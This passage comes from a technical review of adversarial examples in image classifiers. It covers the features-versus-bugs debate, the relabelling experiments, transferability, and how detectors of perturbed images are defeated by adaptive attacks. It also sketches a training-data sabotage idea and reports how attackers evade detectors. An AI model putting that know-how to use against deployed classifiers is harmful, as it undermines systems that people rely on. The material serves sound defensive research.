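Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even for $\gamma = 0$. Suppose a feature averages +0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. If an attacker can shift it by 0.3, it still averages 0.5 toward the correct class, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 2, the average becomes −1.2, which indicates the wrong class, so the feature is non-robust.

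The definition doesn't refer to human perception, so a non-robust feature could in principle be visible to people. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any feature that correlates with the label helps lower the loss.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature is empty because every dataset has such features. For any robust feature, we can invent a second function that gives the same values on every natural image but different values on slightly altered ones, and that function meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits some odd constructions, but argue that a network couldn't learn to classify photographs from those. Their case therefore depends more on the experiment than on the definition.

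### The relabelling experiment

In their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture towards a target class, trained a new network on the perturbed pictures with the target classes as labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs. They computed the perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD. For CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

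In one version, each image's target class was random, so the visible object doesn't help predict the label. In the other, the target was the next class in the list, so every dog image had the label "frog".

The fixed shift is the stronger test because the visible object predicts the training label perfectly. A network that learned from the visible objects would label every dog in the test set a frog and score 0%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. To score well, a network has to learn from the faint perturbations despite a much more obvious signal that leads to wrong answers.

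The fixed shift also deals with robust feature leakage. Perturbing a dog towards "cat" may add traces of robust cat features. With random targets, a new network could learn from these traces because no stronger robust feature predicts the label. Gabriel Goh measured the leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. With a fixed shift, the visible dog predicts the label more strongly than the traces do, so the network would probably rely on them less.

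Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*) later ran both versions on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs. The simplified ImageNet has nine classes.

| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues, simplified ImageNet | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
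|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.6% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 87.9% | 63.3% | 46.8% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed shift | 64.4% | 43.7% | 21.9% | 33.4% |

The basic result holds up, since every score is well above chance. The size of the effect is less certain, especially for the fixed shift, where CIFAR-10 scores range from 21.9% to 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the fixed-shift network predicted the shifted label, the label paired with the visible object in training. It did so for only 16.2% of test photographs, compared with 43.7% for the true label. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust model, the new network predicted the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Perturbations within this budget rarely change a robust model's prediction, so those computed on it contained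 little information about the target class, and the new network learned from the visible objects instead.

Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose an attacker adds faint frog patterns to every picture of a dog and leaves the correct label, "dog". A network trained on these pictures may learn that frog patterns mean "dog" and then call real frogs dogs. If the attacker does this for all ten classes, the 43.7% figure implies that the network would give 43.7% of clean photographs the wrong label the attacker intended.

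### How a faint pattern can outweigh a visible object

A linear model with two classes shows how this kind of learning is possible. Suppose the old classifier has weights $w$, and each training picture $x_i$ gets a random label $t_i$ of +1 or −1. The most effective L2 perturbation towards that label is $\epsilon\, t_i\, w / \|w\|$. If the new classifier's weights $v$ are simply the average of each label times its altered picture, then

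$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\Big(x_i + \epsilon\, t_i \frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i x_i$$

The perturbation always enters with the same sign, because $t_i^2 = 1$, while the photographs enter with random signs and mostly cancel. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 3,072 pixel values, the first term is typically 0.009 per value. Suppose the photographs typically differ from their average by 0.25 per value. A single photograph is about 28 times as strong as its perturbation, but over 50,000 photographs the second term shrinks to 0.25/√50,000, or about 0.001. The new weights therefore point in nearly the same direction as the old ones, even though every training picture looks randomly labeled.

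With a fixed shift, the second term doesn't cancel. With more pictures, it converges to the average difference between the two classes, with the wrong sign. This is one reason to expect lower accuracy from the fixed shift.

The same calculation works for any $w$, including random static. The new classifier would copy the static just as closely, but would do no better than guessing on clean photographs. A network can learn any consistent pattern, useful or not, so the test on clean photographs is essential.

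### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran set out to make perturbations that fool one network without containing any features of the target class. He attacked a ResNet-18, $f$, with the help of ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks confident in the true class $y$. With an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255, the attack succeeded against $f$ on 98.6% of pictures. A newly trained ResNet-18, not among the ten, gave the target label to only 0.8% of pictures, compared with 52.1% when the perturbations came from ordinary PGD.

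Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed shift:

| Perturbations in the training pictures | New network gives the true label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost entirely from the visible objects when the perturbations did not transfer. Crawford and colleagues found the same in their replication, where accuracy was 7.8% for a fixed shift and 11.3% for random targets.

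The 11.3% from random targets is the more informative of the two figures. The second term in Nakkiran's attack can strengthen features of the original class, and a fixed shift consistently pairs those features with the wrong label. This could lower the score even if the perturbations contained some features of the target class. With random targets, the original class is unrelated to the label, and the new network still did barely better than guessing. These perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that a new network can use to recognise the target class.

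Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little random noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple brightness rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had learned even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction for almost every test picture. Adversarial examples can therefore come from memorising wrong labels, even when the data has no non-robust features.

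In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They argued that if even some do, fixing the bugs in a network would not make it robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they also acknowledged that the comments had shown where their explanation could be clearer.

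They also argued that networks trained with a fixed shift follow the perturbation more than the visible object. That was true in their own experiment, but not in Nakkiran's L-infinity run, where the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, even with ordinary PGD. Which signal a network follows more seems to depend on the attack and the training.

### Telling features from bugs

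An adversarial example may work by changing predictive features of the data, or it may be an adversarial bug, which works without changing any of them. Nakkiran showed that both kinds exist, but he designed his perturbations to show this. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often an ordinary attack produces bugs.

Their measure assumes that networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, learn much the same features. A perturbation that changes those features should affect all the networks, while one that exploits a blind spot in a single network should leave the others almost unmoved. For each attacked network, Crawford and colleagues trained four more and averaged their probabilities. They then compared the averages for the original picture, $p$, and for the adversarial example, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

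$$JS(p, q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

Finally, they divided the result by the average distance between clean pictures of the original class and clean pictures of the class that the attacked network now predicts. A value of 0 means that the four networks' output hasn't changed, and a value of 1 means that it has changed as much as it would, on average, if a clean picture of the new class had replaced one of the original class.

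Suppose the four networks assign, on average, 99% probability to the correct animal in clean cat and dog images and 1% to the other. A perturbation that lowers the probability of "cat" from 99% to 98% then gives a metric of about 0.04, and one that lowers it to 90% gives about 0.19. A threshold of 0.05 therefore selects perturbations that barely change the other networks' predictions.

Crawford and colleagues ran targeted PGD attacks with 100 steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns of the table include only attacks that changed the label.

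| Budget, out of 255 | Accuracy under attack | Metric under 0.01 | Metric under 0.05 | Metric under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With the 0.05 threshold, about half of the successful examples were bugs at a budget of 1, and almost none were at a budget of 8. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, the share of bugs fell from 22.3% at a budget of 3 to 0.7% at a budget of 16.

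The falling percentages don't fully reflect how common bugs are, because few attacks succeed at the smallest budget. The network labels 94.1% of clean pictures correctly, so an attack with a budget of 1 changes the label of roughly 28% of all pictures. About 14% of all pictures therefore yield a bug at a budget of 1, compared with 29% at 3, 10% at 5 and 0.1% at 8.

Bugs still exist at a budget of 8, where Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every picture. Crawford and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks favour features over bugs once the budget is large enough to change features. PGD also keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so an example that starts as a bug may pick up features of the target in later steps. The 0.1% therefore describes what PGD tends to find, and a different attack could find something else.

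Crawford and colleagues checked their measure by applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. Features therefore survive the kinds of change that a network learns to ignore, but bugs usually don't, as one would expect of blind spots in one set of weights.

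This check used examples built to leave other networks unaffected. It would be more convincing to collect the ordinary PGD examples with low scores at a budget of 1, train a new network on them and see whether it learns anything. Without such a test, some of them may be misclassified. For example, suppose the attacked network is only 60% sure that a picture shows a cat, while the other four are 99.9% sure. A perturbation that weakens the same cat feature in all five networks might cut the odds of "cat" by a factor of 2.25. The attacked network falls to 40% and changes its answer, but the others fall only to 99.8%, which gives a metric of about 0.01. The perturbation counts as a bug although it works through a shared feature. Attacks with a tiny budget succeed mostly on pictures that the network was unsure about, so the 51.4% could include many such cases. (Crawford and colleagues themselves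 think that bugs and features lie on a continuous spectrum.)

Changing how the network learns gives better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial examples, it rose steeply around bugs and more gently around the others. They then trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1, the share of bugs among successful examples fell from 51.4% to 9.2%.

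The features, however, remained just as fragile. Crawford and colleagues estimated that the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes them averaged 0.013 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 3 levels out of 255) with and without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 0.051 (about 13 levels) for an adversarially trained network. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore removes many bugs without making the features harder to change, while adversarial training does make them harder to change. Of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, 26.1% were still bugs at a budget of 8, and the share fell to 2.3% only at a budget of 32.

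### What kind of features are they?

New networks can learn from most ordinary perturbations at common budgets, but this doesn't show whether the patterns resemble anything. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the patterns are shortcuts that work only for networks trained with labels. It compares ordinary supervised training with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and training a diffusion model.

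They used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, not the relabelled pictures described above. It starts from one picture and alters it until a network's last hidden layer responds as it does to a second picture. The altered picture gets the second picture's label. With an ordinary network, the altered picture still looks like the first, so the label depends on a faint pattern. With a robust network, it visibly changes to resemble the second.

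Li and colleagues trained each of four methods on pictures made with a robust network and, separately, on pictures made with an ordinary one, then fitted a linear classifier to the features the method learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs, and used the lowest of the four ratios as the score. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.791 for the robust network's pictures and 0.307 for the ordinary network's.

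Networks trained on perturbations can classify clean photographs, so Li and colleagues' comparison of non-robust features to a backdoor doesn't fit well. A backdoor is an arbitrary pattern that someone plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. Clean photographs don't contain the pattern, so a network that had learned nothing else couldn't classify them.

The low score may also have a simpler explanation. Training without labels doesn't favour the faint pattern over any other fine detail, so the network will mostly learn to represent the visible object. In the pictures made with an ordinary network, that object is unrelated to the label, a mismatch that the pictures made with a robust network don't have. The experiment is good evidence that label-free methods miss these patterns, but it doesn't show that the patterns fail to predict the class in real photographs.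 It also suggests that the patterns are unlike the prominent shapes and colours that all four methods learn.

Springer and colleagues proposed that non-robust features are often small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which look meaningless by themselves. Alternatively, these features could be unrelated quirks of the dataset, such as a faint texture that happens to be common in pictures of cats. To decide between these explanations, they trained networks on relabelled perturbations and tested them on pictures altered to match the responses of a robust network. In principle, only robust features could help with those pictures, so a network that had learned only quirks should do no better than guessing.

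The networks trained with random targets labelled 21% to 23% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly when the pictures came from robust networks. With a fixed shift, the figure was 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the fixed-shift network scored 22% to 24%. Since the fixed shift penalises any use of the visible object, the ImageNet result is fairly strong evidence that perturbations carry class information a new model can learn, while the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence.

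Pictures made with a robust network can still contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on such pictures gives a fairly robust network, with 48.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after training on the original photographs. But under a stronger L-infinity attack, with a budget of 8, Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained this way had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks changed shared features, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from pictures that weren't supposed to contain useful ones. This makes Springer and colleagues' test less conclusive, but it supports their main point that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate.

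Menn and colleagues attribute part of the relabelling result to features that people could recognise, but they didn't test this by training a network. Most of what they saw in averaged perturbations was masking, a faint negative of the original object, which can't explain the result. A new network can't learn what a frog looks like from a picture of a dog in which the attack has only weakened the dog. With a fixed shift, the network could learn only that a fainter dog is a frog. The explanation requires perturbations that add recognisable traits of the target class, and they had much weaker evidence for these.

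The control experiment of Ilyas and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much recognisable features could contribute. Perturbations from robust models look more like pictures, and with random targets they gave 25.2% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for perturbations from an ordinary network. So faint robust features can teach a new network something, but probably not most of what it learned in the original experiment. (The 25.2% may be somewhat low, because accuracy fell as training went on and Ilyas and colleagues reported the final value.)

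### Why perturbations transfer

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-shift pictures made with a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the ones that had learned more from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

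How well perturbations transfer between networks seems to depend more on the training method than on the architecture. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one had learned from labels and the other by contrastive learning. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation if different training methods lead networks to rely on different fragile patterns.

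Springer and colleagues also report that perturbations computed on robust models transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. This makes sense if non-robust features are often parts of visible objects, because a perturbation that changes a larger part of an object will also change many of its small details, including some that only certain networks rely on. Menn and colleagues' explanation, that networks share features people can recognise, fits this result too, but transfer doesn't require recognisable features. For example, the universal perturbations of Jetley and colleagues pushed networks strongly towards "frog" without looking like frogs.

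Bugs, by contrast, fail to transfer almost by definition, since Crawford and colleagues identify them by their lack of effect on other networks. Their more useful finding is that the share of bugs falls as the budget grows. At a budget of 1 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, an attacker should expect many of the perturbations that fool one network to fail on a second, even if it has the same design. At a budget of 8, nearly all of the successful perturbations change features that other networks share, although Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attack produced the intended label on a new network only 52.1% of the time.

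The budget also affects what people could see in a perturbation. If a perturbation is a bug, it contains little or no information about the target class, so amplifying or averaging it won't reveal a picture of that class. A perturbation that changes shared features is image-like in that a new network can learn the class from it, but those features may be fragments or textures that people wouldn't connect with the class.

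## Can the structure of perturbations be used to detect or remove them?

A new network can learn from the patterns in perturbations, so a defender might be able to exploit them too. A detector examines each picture for signs of a perturbation and rejects suspicious ones, while a purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Both have worked well against attacks designed without regard to them, with detection rates close to 100% in some tests. They have done much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

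### Comparing sets of images

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They looked for the difference with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of images differ more than two sets from the same source would.

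The test needs a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two images are. The score is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they get further apart. For clean images $x$ and suspect images $y$, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within the sets with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(x, y)]$$

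If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set and 0.4 between the two sets, the squared MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. It should be close to zero for two sets drawn from the same source.

On MNIST, 50 FGSM examples were enough for the test to find a difference in all 200 repetitions. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.275 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 70 levels out of 255. The test needed 100 examples from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Even 500 examples were not enough for an attack on a decision tree, which changed one pixel on average.

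The MMD also responds to harmless changes. It was 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.281 for FGSM examples with a budget of 0.07, and 0.306 for digits that Grosse and colleagues had mirrored. A large value therefore shows that the images are unusual but doesn't establish that someone has attacked them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own CW attack. It found no difference with 100 MNIST images or even 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is because the perturbations barely change a kernel that depends only on the distance between pixel values, as a rough calculation shows. If pixel values typically vary by 0.25 around their average, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs have a squared distance of about 384. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.169, which adds about 0.03 to that squared distance if the perturbation is unrelated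 to the difference between the photographs.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) got the test to detect adversarial data by replacing the usual kernel with one based on a deep network, tuning the test for sensitivity and allowing for adversarial examples that are not independent of one another. *USAD* (2026) continues this approach, comparing a reference set of clean images with a set of suspect ones. Such tests could reveal repeated attacks on a system, but they can't identify which images in the set are adversarial.

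### Checking one image at a time

Grosse and colleagues detected individual adversarial images by adding an extra class to the classifier and training it to put adversarial examples there. On MNIST, this classifier flagged 99.8% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.2 and 83.8% of JSMA examples. Its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The method did much worse on photographs. When Carlini and Wagner tested it on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, it detected 70% of adversarial examples but also flagged 40% of unaltered images.

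Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector on their finding that adversarial examples put more weight than natural images on the later principal components, which account for little of the variation in the data. Carlini and Wagner saw the same difference on MNIST and traced it to the black border around each digit. The border pixels are almost always zero, so the last 74 of the 784 components contribute less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, and an attack that brightens the border even slightly stands out. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, so the detector had relied on a peculiarity of MNIST rather than a general property of perturbations.

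Other detectors use the classifier's hidden activations, the values its layers compute before the logits. Metzen and colleagues trained a second network on these values. Carlini and Wagner tested this detector on CIFAR-10, where it detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the CW attack, the best version they could train detected 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Feinman and colleagues instead measured how close a picture's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training pictures with the same predicted label. This worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples were closer to their new class than the original photographs were to theirs. Many perturbations add features that the network associates with the new class, which could help explain this result.

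Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures, suggests another way to detect perturbations. Hiding a message usually changes many pixels slightly, which disturbs the normal relationship between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the pixels in a patch of sky all have the same value, and an attack randomly adds 2 to or subtracts 2 from each. About half of the neighbouring pairs would still be equal, and the rest would differ by 4. Counting the differences between neighbours would reveal this pattern. It would be harder to find in grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ. A smooth perturbation would hardly affect the counts.

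*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector by Liu and colleagues that combines steganalysis with estimates of how likely an attack is to have modified the pixels. The paper's own detector uses the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves. The detector is a logistic regression trained on the strengths of all these waves but not their positions. A small shift of the object changes many pixel values but hardly affects these strengths, so the detector can check for the same signs of an attack wherever they occur.

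They attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and trained a separate detector for each attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD had an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 8 out of 255. DeepFool and CW had no fixed budget and searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would fool the network. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example higher than a random clean image, so guessing gives 50%. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the other published figures.

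| Attack | AUC | Adversarial examples detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.5% | about 2% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 93.5% | about 6.5% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 93.3% | about 6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 53.2% | 35% to 40% |
| CW | 56.1% | 51.0% | about 42% |

The detector was useful only against the three attacks that use their full budget and keep only the sign of the gradient, which adds fine grain to the perturbation. It was hardly better than guessing against DeepFool and CW. A detector that used the positions of the waves instead of their strengths failed against all five attacks. Harder and colleagues detected all five well by applying the Fourier transform to hidden activations, but this requires access to the network.

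Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, applied the same idea to AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255. Their detector was 100% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% accurate on ImageNet when it used only the images, and 100% and 98.7% accurate when it used hidden activations. They contrast this with adversarially trained networks, which at the time were about 66% accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The comparison is uneven, because the attack targeted the classifier and not the detector.

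### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most of these tests, half of the pictures were adversarial. Attacks might be far rarer in deployment, in which case a much larger share of the pictures a detector flags would be clean.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and one image in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million images, there are 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about one in 100. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images are attacks, the share of correct flags is

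$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. If half of the images were attacks, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

When attacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. In this example, catching every attack would add only one correct flag, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all flags would be correct. The FGSM detector of Harder and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of about 2%, so fewer than one in 200 of its flags would be correct here.

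Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is much more informative than overall accuracy, but even 1% is too high for many uses. A false alarm is a minor inconvenience if the system only asks someone to take another photograph, but it may have serious consequences if the system blocks a payment or stops a car.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

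Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how the defender built it but not its exact weights, and one who knows everything about it. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten defences.

The table gives results for five of the detectors. Distances are the average L2 norm of the perturbation before and after the attacker took the detector into account.

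| Detector | Dataset | Attack that ignores the detector | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | Detects 98.5% | Succeeds every time, distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| PCA coefficients | MNIST | Detects the attack | Evades detection |
| Network trained on hidden activations | CIFAR-10 | Detects 81%, with 28% false alarms | Evades detection, distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
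| Distance from training pictures in the last hidden layer | MNIST | Detects the attack | Evades detection, distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off | CIFAR-10 | Detects 95% | 98% success, distance rises about fivefold to 1.1 |

A percentage increase in distance can be misleading when the original distance is tiny. The detector trained on hidden activations forced the attacker to use a perturbation 34% larger, but the resulting distance of 0.227 is still equivalent to changing every pixel value by about one level out of 255. People could not tell the altered photographs from the originals. The only large perturbations were on MNIST, where a distance of 3.81 starts to be noticeable.

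Feinman and colleagues' other detector, in the last row, was the hardest to evade. It runs the classifier many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and flags a picture if the outputs disagree. To evade it, a perturbation has to fool many slightly different networks, which is about as hard as transferring to an unknown network. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken, although people still could not see the successful perturbations on CIFAR-10.

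The same detector shows how easily a poorly set up attack can overstate robustness. It still detected 60% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then fixed a problem in how they had set up the attack, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time.

Hiding the detector's weights doesn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of Grosse and colleagues' MNIST classifier on half of the data and used it to attack a second copy trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without the defence, and the average distance from the original images was only 4% larger.

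Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial examples from natural images. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise the output of particular attacks. An attack designed only to change the label can leave a telltale pattern in the spectrum or the hidden activations, because its objective does not penalise one. But an image has many adversarial perturbations, so an attacker can often find one without that pattern. Detecting 100% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples is therefore evidence about the perturbations AutoAttack produces, not about every perturbation within the same budget.

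### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust within a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust within $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be impractically slow. Detecting an attack may therefore be little easier than classifying the picture correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

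In the proof, the detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a picture of a dog if it labels the original "dog" and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either answers "dog" or rejects it. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use that picture's label.
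3. If there is no such picture, choose a label at random.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 levels out of 255, and an attacker changes the dog picture by up to 4. If the detector rejects the altered picture, the search in step 2 will find an accepted one, because the original is at most 4 away. Any accepted picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must label it "dog". The classifier therefore always answers "dog". The argument is the same as in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

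The search makes the classifier slow. If pixel values are whole numbers and each can change by up to 4 in either direction, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $9^{3072}$ neighbours, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster searches may exist, but none guarantees finding an accepted picture.

Even so, the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr collected results for 14 detectors and worked out a lower bound on the accuracy each one claimed, counting a rejected adversarial example as a success. He then compared it with the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the budget. Some of his comparisons are:

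| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
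| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The papers on 12 of the 14 detectors claimed more than the best classifiers could do. If true, these claims would imply a breakthrough in robust classification that none of the papers had announced. The tests were most likely too weak, since most used only fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues claimed that another detector had at least 74% accuracy on MNIST for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one with the other.

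The same check casts doubt on Lorenz and colleagues' result if the result is taken as a claim about all attacks. Perfect detection at a budget of 8 would imply that a classifier can reach about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a budget of 4, which matches an ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures. The best robust classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%.

Passing the check doesn't mean that a detector works. For Harder and colleagues' BIM detector, the missed attacks, false alarms and VGG-16's ordinary mistakes add up to about 70%, which is below 79%. The figure is unremarkable mainly because VGG-16 mislabels 17% of clean pictures. It also doesn't measure how the detector would perform against an adaptive attack.

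Tramèr's result doesn't rule out all detection. A detector can still recognise a particular attack, which may be enough if attackers use standard tools and don't adapt. The theorem concerns single pictures, so it doesn't apply to tests on whole sets of pictures. It also assumes a distance under which two small changes combined are no larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual distance for adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that cover part of a picture, doesn't meet this condition.

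Tramèr proved that any classifier robust to perturbations of size up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust to perturbations twice as large, up to $\epsilon$, though this again requires a slow search. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any other picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it. This also rejects some clean pictures near a decision boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean pictures is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

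Results for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, fit this closely. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, and a certified detector reached 37% at a budget of 8. When the budgets were doubled to 8 and 16, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The biggest open question is whether the slow search matters. It would matter if robust classification were easy with unlimited computing time, because a good detector would then be less surprising. Tramèr doubts that it is easy, because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. This evidence comes from current methods and doesn't prove the point, so an efficient and robust detector remains possible.

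### Filtering out the perturbation

A purifier processes every picture without first testing whether it is adversarial. This relies on the processing preserving the object better than the perturbation, so it should work if perturbations differ enough from natural images.

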